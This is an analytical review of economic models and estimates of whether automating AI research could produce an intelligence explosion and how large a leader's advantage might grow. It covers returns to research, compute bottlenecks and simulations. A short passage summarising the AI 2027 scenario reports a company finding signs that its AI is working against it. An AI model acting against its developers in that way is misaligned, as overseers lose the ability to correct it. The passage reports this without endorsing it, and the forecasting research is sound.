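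On this account, the leader's advantage grows only while the rounds are getting shorter. Suppose each round doubles A. If the minimum generation time, meaning the length of the shortest round, is one month, a leader four months ahead is four rounds ahead and has a gap of 16x, which stays constant until the leader approaches the ceiling. If it is half a month, the leader is eight rounds ahead and the gap is 256x. Because halving the minimum generation time squares the gap, it is one of the most important numbers for predicting whether a small lead could be decisive. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times.

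Ord points out that progress could stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, both of which may be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. A shortage of training data could leave a very intelligent system unable to learn certain skills. An explosion might also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two projects could then stop at different levels, and a leader with a better type of AI could stay ahead permanently, contrary to the earlier assumption that the follower always catches up after the leader stops.

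Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any of the more exotic kinds of growth. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, g would already be 10, as in the earlier examples.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with instant training runs, a developer might not be able to use all of its AI researchers. In the standard model, λ reduces the value of extra researchers by the same proportion however many there already are, so a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Philip Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to cut the cost of making robots at a factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because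 they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers do useful work at the same time. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to coordinate them. If a developer can run 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only a million, running 40 million won't help.

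Trammell argues that a developer couldn't try every experiment at once and pick the best result, however many chips it had. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could only be 0 or 1, storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Training also consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips wouldn't shorten that wait, though faster chips would.

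AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump. But copies of one system tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard model still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, and the leader's advantage would grow to a certain size and stay there.

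This makes past data weaker evidence for an explosion. If the quality of AI software has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, both Trammell's model and the standard one predict that software research alone won't cause an explosion. If it has grown faster, the standard model predicts an explosion, but the prediction of Trammell's model also depends on another number, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what group size extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

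Limits on parallel work could protect a small lead from a richer rival. The follower with four times the chips would not overtake if it had no way to use the extra researchers. But the leader also couldn't get much further ahead by buying chips, and its coordination methods would be one more secret to steal. Trammell also notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start competing companies. He says this could speed up innovation, but it would also close off one of the main ways know-how spreads.

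### Linked loops and tasks that resist automation

Software and chip research can together sustain an explosion even if neither could alone. The amount of AI labour depends on both the efficiency of the software and the power of the chips, and AI can work on both. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Either loop would fade on its own. But when research effort doubles, software improves by 0.7 of a doubling and chips by 0.5, so AI labour grows by 1.2 doublings. Progress accelerates because this is more than the one doubling of research effort that produced it.

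*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks of this kind, in which progress in one field helps research in others. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

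Some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and these could hold back everything else. If people have to do a tenth of the work in each project, and AI does the rest instantly, projects finish only ten times faster. Speeding them up further requires automating more of the work. Cutting the human share to a hundredth, for example, raises the maximum speedup to 100. The pace of automation therefore matters a lot in Davidson and colleagues' model, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones similarly finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

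Adding loops makes continued acceleration more likely but dominance by one project less likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These estimates are judgements backed by qualitative arguments. In a review of economic research on advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth, but that automating research without fully automating production might not transform the economy.

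The feedback loops most likely to continue are therefore the slow ones that depend on factories in many countries, so a six-year explosion would probably spread its gains more widely than a software explosion lasting months. A large state that controlled much of its own chip industry would be better placed to keep those gains than any AI company.

### What the equations cannot supply

The theory identifies which parameters matter, but not their values. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r above 1, though with wide uncertainty, and there is even less evidence about the shortest generation time or the growth of parallelization technology. The model predicts opposite futures for an r of 0.95 and an r of 1.05, and no current method could reliably distinguish those two values.

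Watching an explosion begin might not settle the question either. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a vertical asymptote, though an economist using the standard model might conclude that it was heading for one. Measurements over a limited period are some evidence about what comes next, but they can't rule out a sudden slowdown or a new burst of acceleration.

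The difficulty of comparing cheaper AI with more capable AI also affects estimates of r. The standard model counts extra copies of the same system, but existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a developer a better system rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

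Ord says that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. He considers them a possible lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better option. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. Whether progress counts as exponential or faster can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

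Some measures could go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a person. If a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, its score would be infinite, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas. Ord has a similar worry about effective compute. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, and even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels where no such check exists, as is largely the case in diplomacy and military strategy.

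## What past research data say about the returns to AI research

Researchers can't observe the returns to research effort directly, so they infer r by comparing how fast software efficiency has risen with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. This ratio equals λ/β in the standard model if both growth rates have been steady. Most central estimates for AI are a little above 1, so fully automated research would accelerate. But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out values below 1, and they come from years when compute was growing quickly.

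### Counting papers and counting inputs

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI. They used existing estimates of how much less compute each field needs every year to match an earlier result. They counted papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic work, as a proxy for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the proxy as the number of unique authors.

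| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (interpreting images) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. Computer chess has much better records because Elo ratings track the programs' strength over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. So the field with the best data has a central estimate below 1, although chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

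Counting papers also misses work that spills over from other fields. For example, language models add a layer's input to its output, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. Leaving out a neighbouring field biases the estimate of r only if research effort in that field grew at a different rate from the effort that was counted.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure of effort, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They estimated that two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending went on compute, so they gave compute two-thirds of the weight. By this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which makes r about 0.96. The measure leaves out academics, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Including them would raise r, because their numbers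 and compute have probably grown more slowly.

The choice of measure matters a lot. With an r of 1.89, progress in language models would accelerate sharply after full automation, but with an r of 0.96 it would gradually slow down.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assumed that the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

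With λ−β at 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first four take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

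On these numbers, a leader with a four-month head start would have software about 1.8 times as efficient as its follower's after four months and about 18 times as efficient after 17 months.

The calculation ignores limits from compute or data, and the 17 months start only once AI does all of the research. It also uses an implausible λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6, as if researchers made each other more productive and never duplicated one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

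The timing depends heavily on λ, even when the ratio r is unchanged. The tenfold speedup takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

### Whether AI labour can make up for scarce compute

Full automation would give a developer millions of AI researchers but no extra chips for their experiments. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one helps little without the other, like drivers and lorries, and substitutes if one can replace the other, like lorries and trains. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 for perfect complements and higher the more easily one input can replace the other.

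*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines how σ affects the chance of an explosion when the stock of compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the lack of extra compute, and an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, so progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

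When σ is exactly 1, adding labour always helps, but less than adding labour and compute together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r must be cut to a third in this case, because labour accounts for only a third of research spending. Their estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its interval would be only 1.07.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the compute each company used per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, compute and labour are probably substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when labour became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee.

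Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In that case, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, rather than on its total compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. It suggests that labour and compute are almost perfect complements, whereas the earlier version suggested they were strong substitutes.

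If the price of calculation halves while the largest training runs become ten times bigger, an experiment of frontier size costs five times as much. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If researchers need calculation, which was getting cheaper, the growing share suggests that companies were using compute in place of people. But if researchers need frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

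We can't tell from the data which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs, although the two figures may define experiments differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

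The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, which indicates complements. The frontier version's estimate stayed near or below 0 in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even if labour and compute are complements, AI research could speed up a great deal before compute becomes the limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster, enough to turn a lead of months into an enormous gap. The maximum speedup shrinks quickly as σ falls. If labour and compute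 start with equal weight, it is fourfold when σ is 0.67 and twofold when σ is 0.5.

Better algorithms may not remove the bottleneck. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it also lets the company train a more powerful model, and researchers may then need to test their next ideas at that level. They could avoid this problem if they learned to predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might get better at it with more research, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

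A shortage of compute for experiments would also make it easier for a follower with more chips to overtake the leader.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

Past data may also mislead because some software improvements may have helped only because compute was growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the gain has come from algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a large share of the compute in big training runs but a relatively small share in little ones. For example, a hypothetical algorithm might halve the compute needed for a small run and cut it by 90 percent for a run a million times larger. The measured rate of progress then depends on model size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimates progress in pretraining,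 the main phase of training, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

Researchers used to think this effect was minor. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tested for changes in the scaling exponents, which determine how quickly performance improves with more parameters and data. They judged such changes negligible, and in their main model an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) summarises a newer finding by Gundlach's team that much of the progress instead increases the exponent, so that an algorithm saves a larger proportion the more compute the developer has.

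If the newer finding is right, estimates of r are probably too high for an explosion on fixed compute. Developers could still look for ideas that work at their current scale, but they would lose the extra compute savings that came from training ever larger models. Scale-dependent ideas may also look unimpressive in small tests, which makes it more likely that researchers need frontier experiments to recognise them.

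Scale-dependent ideas could also concentrate the gains from AI research. When such an idea becomes public, everyone learns it, but the project with the most compute benefits most. A leader with more chips than its rivals could therefore pull ahead even if it kept no secrets.

Other omissions push r up. Most estimates cover only pretraining, and leave out improvements in later training and in the tools that let a model carry out tasks. They may also undervalue increases in capability. The table below uses the rates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected from several studies, and divides each by the growth in research staff that Tadepalli uses, about 2.4-fold a year. (The calculation compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale.)

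| What the estimate covers | Software progress per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5x | 1.1 |
| Pretraining, assuming equal savings at every scale | 3x | 1.3 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.5 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10x | 2.7 |

These figures count only staff as research input. If compute for experiments also contributed to past progress, research effort grew faster than staff did, and every value of r in the table is too high.

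### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, objects that the standard model assumes all researchers are interchangeable. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks.

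An explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed stock of compute has to be divided among them.

Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Compute for running models is a better guide than compute for training them to how many AI researchers a company could employ. But this estimate relies on the prices of a small set of models over a short period, so he combined it with three estimates based on training. On the combined estimate, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the number of research staff. The resulting r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

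He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the interval of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below the threshold.

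Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and progress exploded in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Progress exploded in 0 percent of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

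Tadepalli's capability estimate makes two strong assumptions. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that real research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. The first assumption could fail for short tasks that take good judgement. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe would stop an explosion.

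Cunningham and colleagues measure the current strength of the feedback loop, without assuming full automation. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents launched. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they think the figure has been rising.

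Crossing the threshold might still produce only a spurt of growth. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also improve some parts of training much faster than others. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, reducing one step's compute to zero only halves the total. An average r from past data can't show the effect of such uneven progress, because human researchers were working on every part at once.

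### Experiments that could separate the readings

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

A trial could vary AI labour as well, giving some teams ten times as many AI researchers with the same chips. Assuming labour and compute start with equal weight, effective research effort would rise about 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is 0. Even a fairly noisy trial could distinguish between these results.

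The teams would then need to test their best ideas in increasingly large training runs. If the same ideas did best in small and large runs, small experiments would be enough and the higher estimate of σ would be more relevant. If the ranking changed with scale, researchers would need frontier experiments. The same runs would show how much of each improvement depended on scale, which is the main doubt that Gundlach's team raises about past data. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data, since an explosion would be less likely if most of the progress came from data.

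Companies could answer some of these questions by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI systems that do research, and only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024. The experiments on scale are harder to do, because the last step requires a training run as large as the biggest in the world, which only a few companies could afford. A company that learned how to get reliable answers from small experiments would also have a strong commercial reason to keep the method secret.

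## Simulations and expert forecasts of how fast and how far progress could go

The returns to research effort determine whether automated research speeds up. The size of an explosion also depends on how fast progress is once AI takes over the work, and on how much room for improvement is left. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden combine estimates of all three in a simulation. They put the chance that software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20 percent. At the recent pace of tenfold growth in effective compute a year, three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase and ten years would be a ten-billionfold increase.

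### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the company's research labour by 900. After that, the company gets no new chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that the systems are safe or legal. Davidson and Houlden also assume that compute and software have each supplied half of recent AI progress. The rest of the simulation depends on four inputs.

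| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limits, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel work, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input, p, corresponds to λ in the standard model, but it is smaller because labour is only part of the research input. If p is 0.3, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only about 23 percent. The r in the table reflects only labour, because the compute for experiments is fixed.

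The time that software takes to double changes by this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

In Davidson and Houlden's model, as in the standard one, each doubling takes less time than the last while r is above 1. They add a ceiling by lowering r with every doubling by a fixed amount, which they choose so that r reaches zero at the effective limits. An explosion therefore starts to slow once r falls below 1, which can happen long before software reaches those limits.

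### One run with the median values

Davidson and Houlden count a software improvement as a doubling if it is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. By this measure, software has recently doubled about every three months. An 8x speed-up cuts the time for the first doubling to about 11 days. Ordinary progress brings four software doublings a year, and software is only half of total AI progress, so a year of AI progress is worth eight doublings. The median distance to the limits is 11 years of progress, or 88 doublings.

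At the start, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the first. Each doubling also lowers r by about 0.014. After 15 doublings, r is down to 1 and progress reaches its top speed, with software doubling every eight and a half days. That is about five times the recent pace of AI progress. The run began at four times that recent pace, so the feedback loop adds only about a third to the speed from the initial jump.

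The company makes one year's worth of progress in 2.7 months, two years' worth in 5 months, and three years' worth in a little over 7. After 12 months, it has made about 4.4 years' worth. It needs another 14 months to reach six.

Now suppose a second project follows the same path four months later and the two share nothing. The leader has about 36 times the follower's effective compute when the follower's own explosion begins, and about 55 times at the peak three months later. The gap falls to 15x after a year and to about 2x after two years, where it stood before the explosion. With median values, the leader therefore gets a real but short-lived advantage, and the gap stays far below the 2,150x that the same four-month lead gave in the earlier example with g = 10.

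In many runs, the gap is much larger than the averages suggest. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. In about 40 percent of runs, at least three years of progress happened within four months, and in about 10 percent, ten years or more did. A leader that is four months ahead and keeps everything secret has a peak gap equal to the progress it makes in its fastest four months, so the gap would reach at least 1,000x in that 40 percent of runs.

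The next table shows how many years of AI progress the rule yields in the first 12 months when one input at a time is set to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians. The median run yields 4.4 years.

| Input changed | At its low end | At its high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 1.0 | 11 (the limit) |
| Distance to the effective limits | 3.4 | 5.2 |
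| Gain from parallel work, p | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The most important input is r, which is also the one that past data leave most uncertain. If r is 0.4, progress fades so quickly that the year brings no more than an ordinary year, despite the 900-fold increase in labour, while if it is 3.6, the company reaches the limits within the year. The distance to the limits has little effect in the first year unless r is high, but it caps the extreme cases, because no run can produce ten years of progress if there is room for only six. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in a single year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of room before the limits or a new kind of AI that improves without needing much more effective compute.

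They also tried two variations. In the first, the company has to halve the time it spends training new systems each time the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up some of its efficiency gains. This hardly changed the results. But this version lets the company keep shortening its training runs as long as it has efficiency gains left to use. If Ord is right that generation time has a minimum, the effect would be larger.

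In the second variation, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent. Because this version starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden gave it a higher r and three more orders of magnitude of room for progress, and they think those values probably explain the increase.

### Where the inputs come from

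The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on a survey of five researchers. They estimated that a workforce of this size would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. When they were asked instead about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 14x. Davidson and Houlden doubled both figures to get the speed-up in software alone, which gives 10x or 28x. The wording of the question therefore changed the estimate almost threefold, and none of the researchers had worked with such a workforce.

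Other methods gave similar figures. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, AI researchers thought they would work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, this implies a speed-up of 21x when an enormous workforce shares the same chips. The growth equation gives about 15x, by multiplying 2.8x from having 30 times as many researchers by 5.5x from having them think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower median of 8x because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

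Their r of 1.2 starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to about 4 to allow for more capable systems and for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2 because the supply of chips is fixed and because ideas should be harder to find by the time AI does all the research. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so a slightly different judgement at any step would turn the median run from a brief acceleration into a slowdown.

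The estimate of the distance to the effective limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI that can do all the research takes 10^28 calculations. A human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matched the brain. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

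They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

- The brain has about 100 trillion connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years. If the rules for training AI models apply to brains, it gets far too little data for its size. Fixing this might be worth between 10x and 100,000x.
- People spend only part of their time learning things relevant to their work (3x to 10x), and much of what they learn from could be clearer or better organised (3x to 300x).
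- The brain has to fit in a skull and send slow signals across it, which rules out some methods open to computers (3x to 100x).
- Some people learn much better than others, so one could combine the best of the variation (3x to 10x). Evolution may also have missed better learning methods altogether (3x to 30x).
- AI systems could share what they know directly, without having to put it into words (3x to 10x).

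Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then add the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude below the human level, which gives a range of 6 to 16.

The reasons are sensible, but the numbers attached to them are guesses. Nothing in the argument explains why better learning methods should yield at most a 30x gain and not 3,000x, and the known limits of physics don't settle it either. The range may also be too high. The largest gain in training efficiency Davidson and Houlden found was about 100x over three years, for matching GPT-2. Their median estimate implies a gain a billion times larger, with no improvement in hardware. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

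The simulation leaves out further chip purchases, which would add to progress at a real company. It could also overstate progress, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at exactly 1, so more AI labour always helps. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is closer to the truth, the 900-fold increase in labour would achieve much less.

### Could it stop after a factor of ten?

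Davidson and Houlden summarise and dispute the view of Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, a leader would gain much less. In the median run, the first order of magnitude takes 2.7 months. A leader four months ahead would reach this lower ceiling before the follower had begun, hold a tenfold gap for a little over a month, and lose it by the end of the seventh month. A rival with ten times as many chips would fully offset the leader's tenfold algorithmic advantage.

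Past progress suggests that one order of magnitude is a low limit, since the compute needed to match GPT-2 has already fallen by much more. But researchers' hardware was growing fast over the same period, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach's team found. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether software can keep improving without more compute, and experiments would be better evidence on this than another simulation.

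### What chips and factories could add

If the software loop stalls, AI could still improve chips or build more of them. Forethought estimates how much each of the three loops could multiply effective compute before it hits physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a leading model | about 12 | 12 |
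| Chip technology | many months to refit factories and print new chips | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 5 on Earth, plus 9 with solar power from space | 23 to 32 |

The software figure comes from the same comparison with the brain and is just as uncertain. Of the six orders of magnitude for chip technology, only about two look achievable with the present kind of chip. The rest would require designs close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for an ordinary computing step. The figure for chip production depends on how much energy people or robots could capture for computing.

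If the link between effective compute and capability holds, software could provide about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology about two more, and chip production another two to five.

Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude, but that would take nearly 17 doublings. If the world's capacity to make chips doubled every year, this growth would take about 17 years, and even if it doubled every three months, it would take about four years. Forethought thinks much faster growth is possible in principle, since fruit flies, whose brains are small computers, can double their numbers in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a general-purpose chip may take longer to make.

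Forethought estimates about a 75 percent chance that the software and chip technology feedback loops together would accelerate progress, and about a 90 percent chance with all three loops, setting aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. The case for chip technology rests on a long record in which each doubling of all research inputs produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The case for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and growth accelerates if they also improve the design.

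Whether a leader benefits depends on what happens between one feedback loop and the next. Forethought sketches three scenarios. In the first, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so growth starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up over years as factories begin to contribute. In the second, software progress stalls after about three orders of magnitude, and the slower loops take over later. A follower four months behind would catch up during the pause, so several projects would be level when the next stage began. Chip makers would also have influence, because they own much of what that stage requires.

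In the third scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in designing and building chips, so growth hardly slows when software nears its limits. This is the only scenario in which a software lead carries over into the industrial stage. By then the leader would need factories as well as algorithms, so it would have to own factories, buy their output or get a government to help.

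### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how long AI would take to get from automating a company's coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues define superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually every mental task.

For comparison, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated how an automated AI company would change with a million times (six orders of magnitude) more effective compute. It might go from 30,000 AI systems as good as top experts to 30 million that think four times as fast, with each one's lead over the top expert as much as three times that expert's lead over the median expert. On his figures, reaching superintelligence in the AI Futures sense would take somewhat less than six orders of magnitude.

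The same group wrote *AI 2027*, in which the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that in the scenario China steals the leading company's model in early 2027 and is then only a few months behind. The company later sees signs that its AI is working against it and considers slowing down to deal with them, but it has only those few months to do so.

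In their newer model, Kokotajlo and Lifland put most weight on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, a company will be short of compute for experiments, so it will gain little from even faster coding and more from choosing better experiments. The central question is therefore whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

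With Lifland's median values, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as fast as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70 percent as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden's range for r implies a nearly 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first, so the two groups differ on the most important number. But the AI Futures simulations also include growth in compute, which can get a company to superintelligence even if the software feedback loop weakens.

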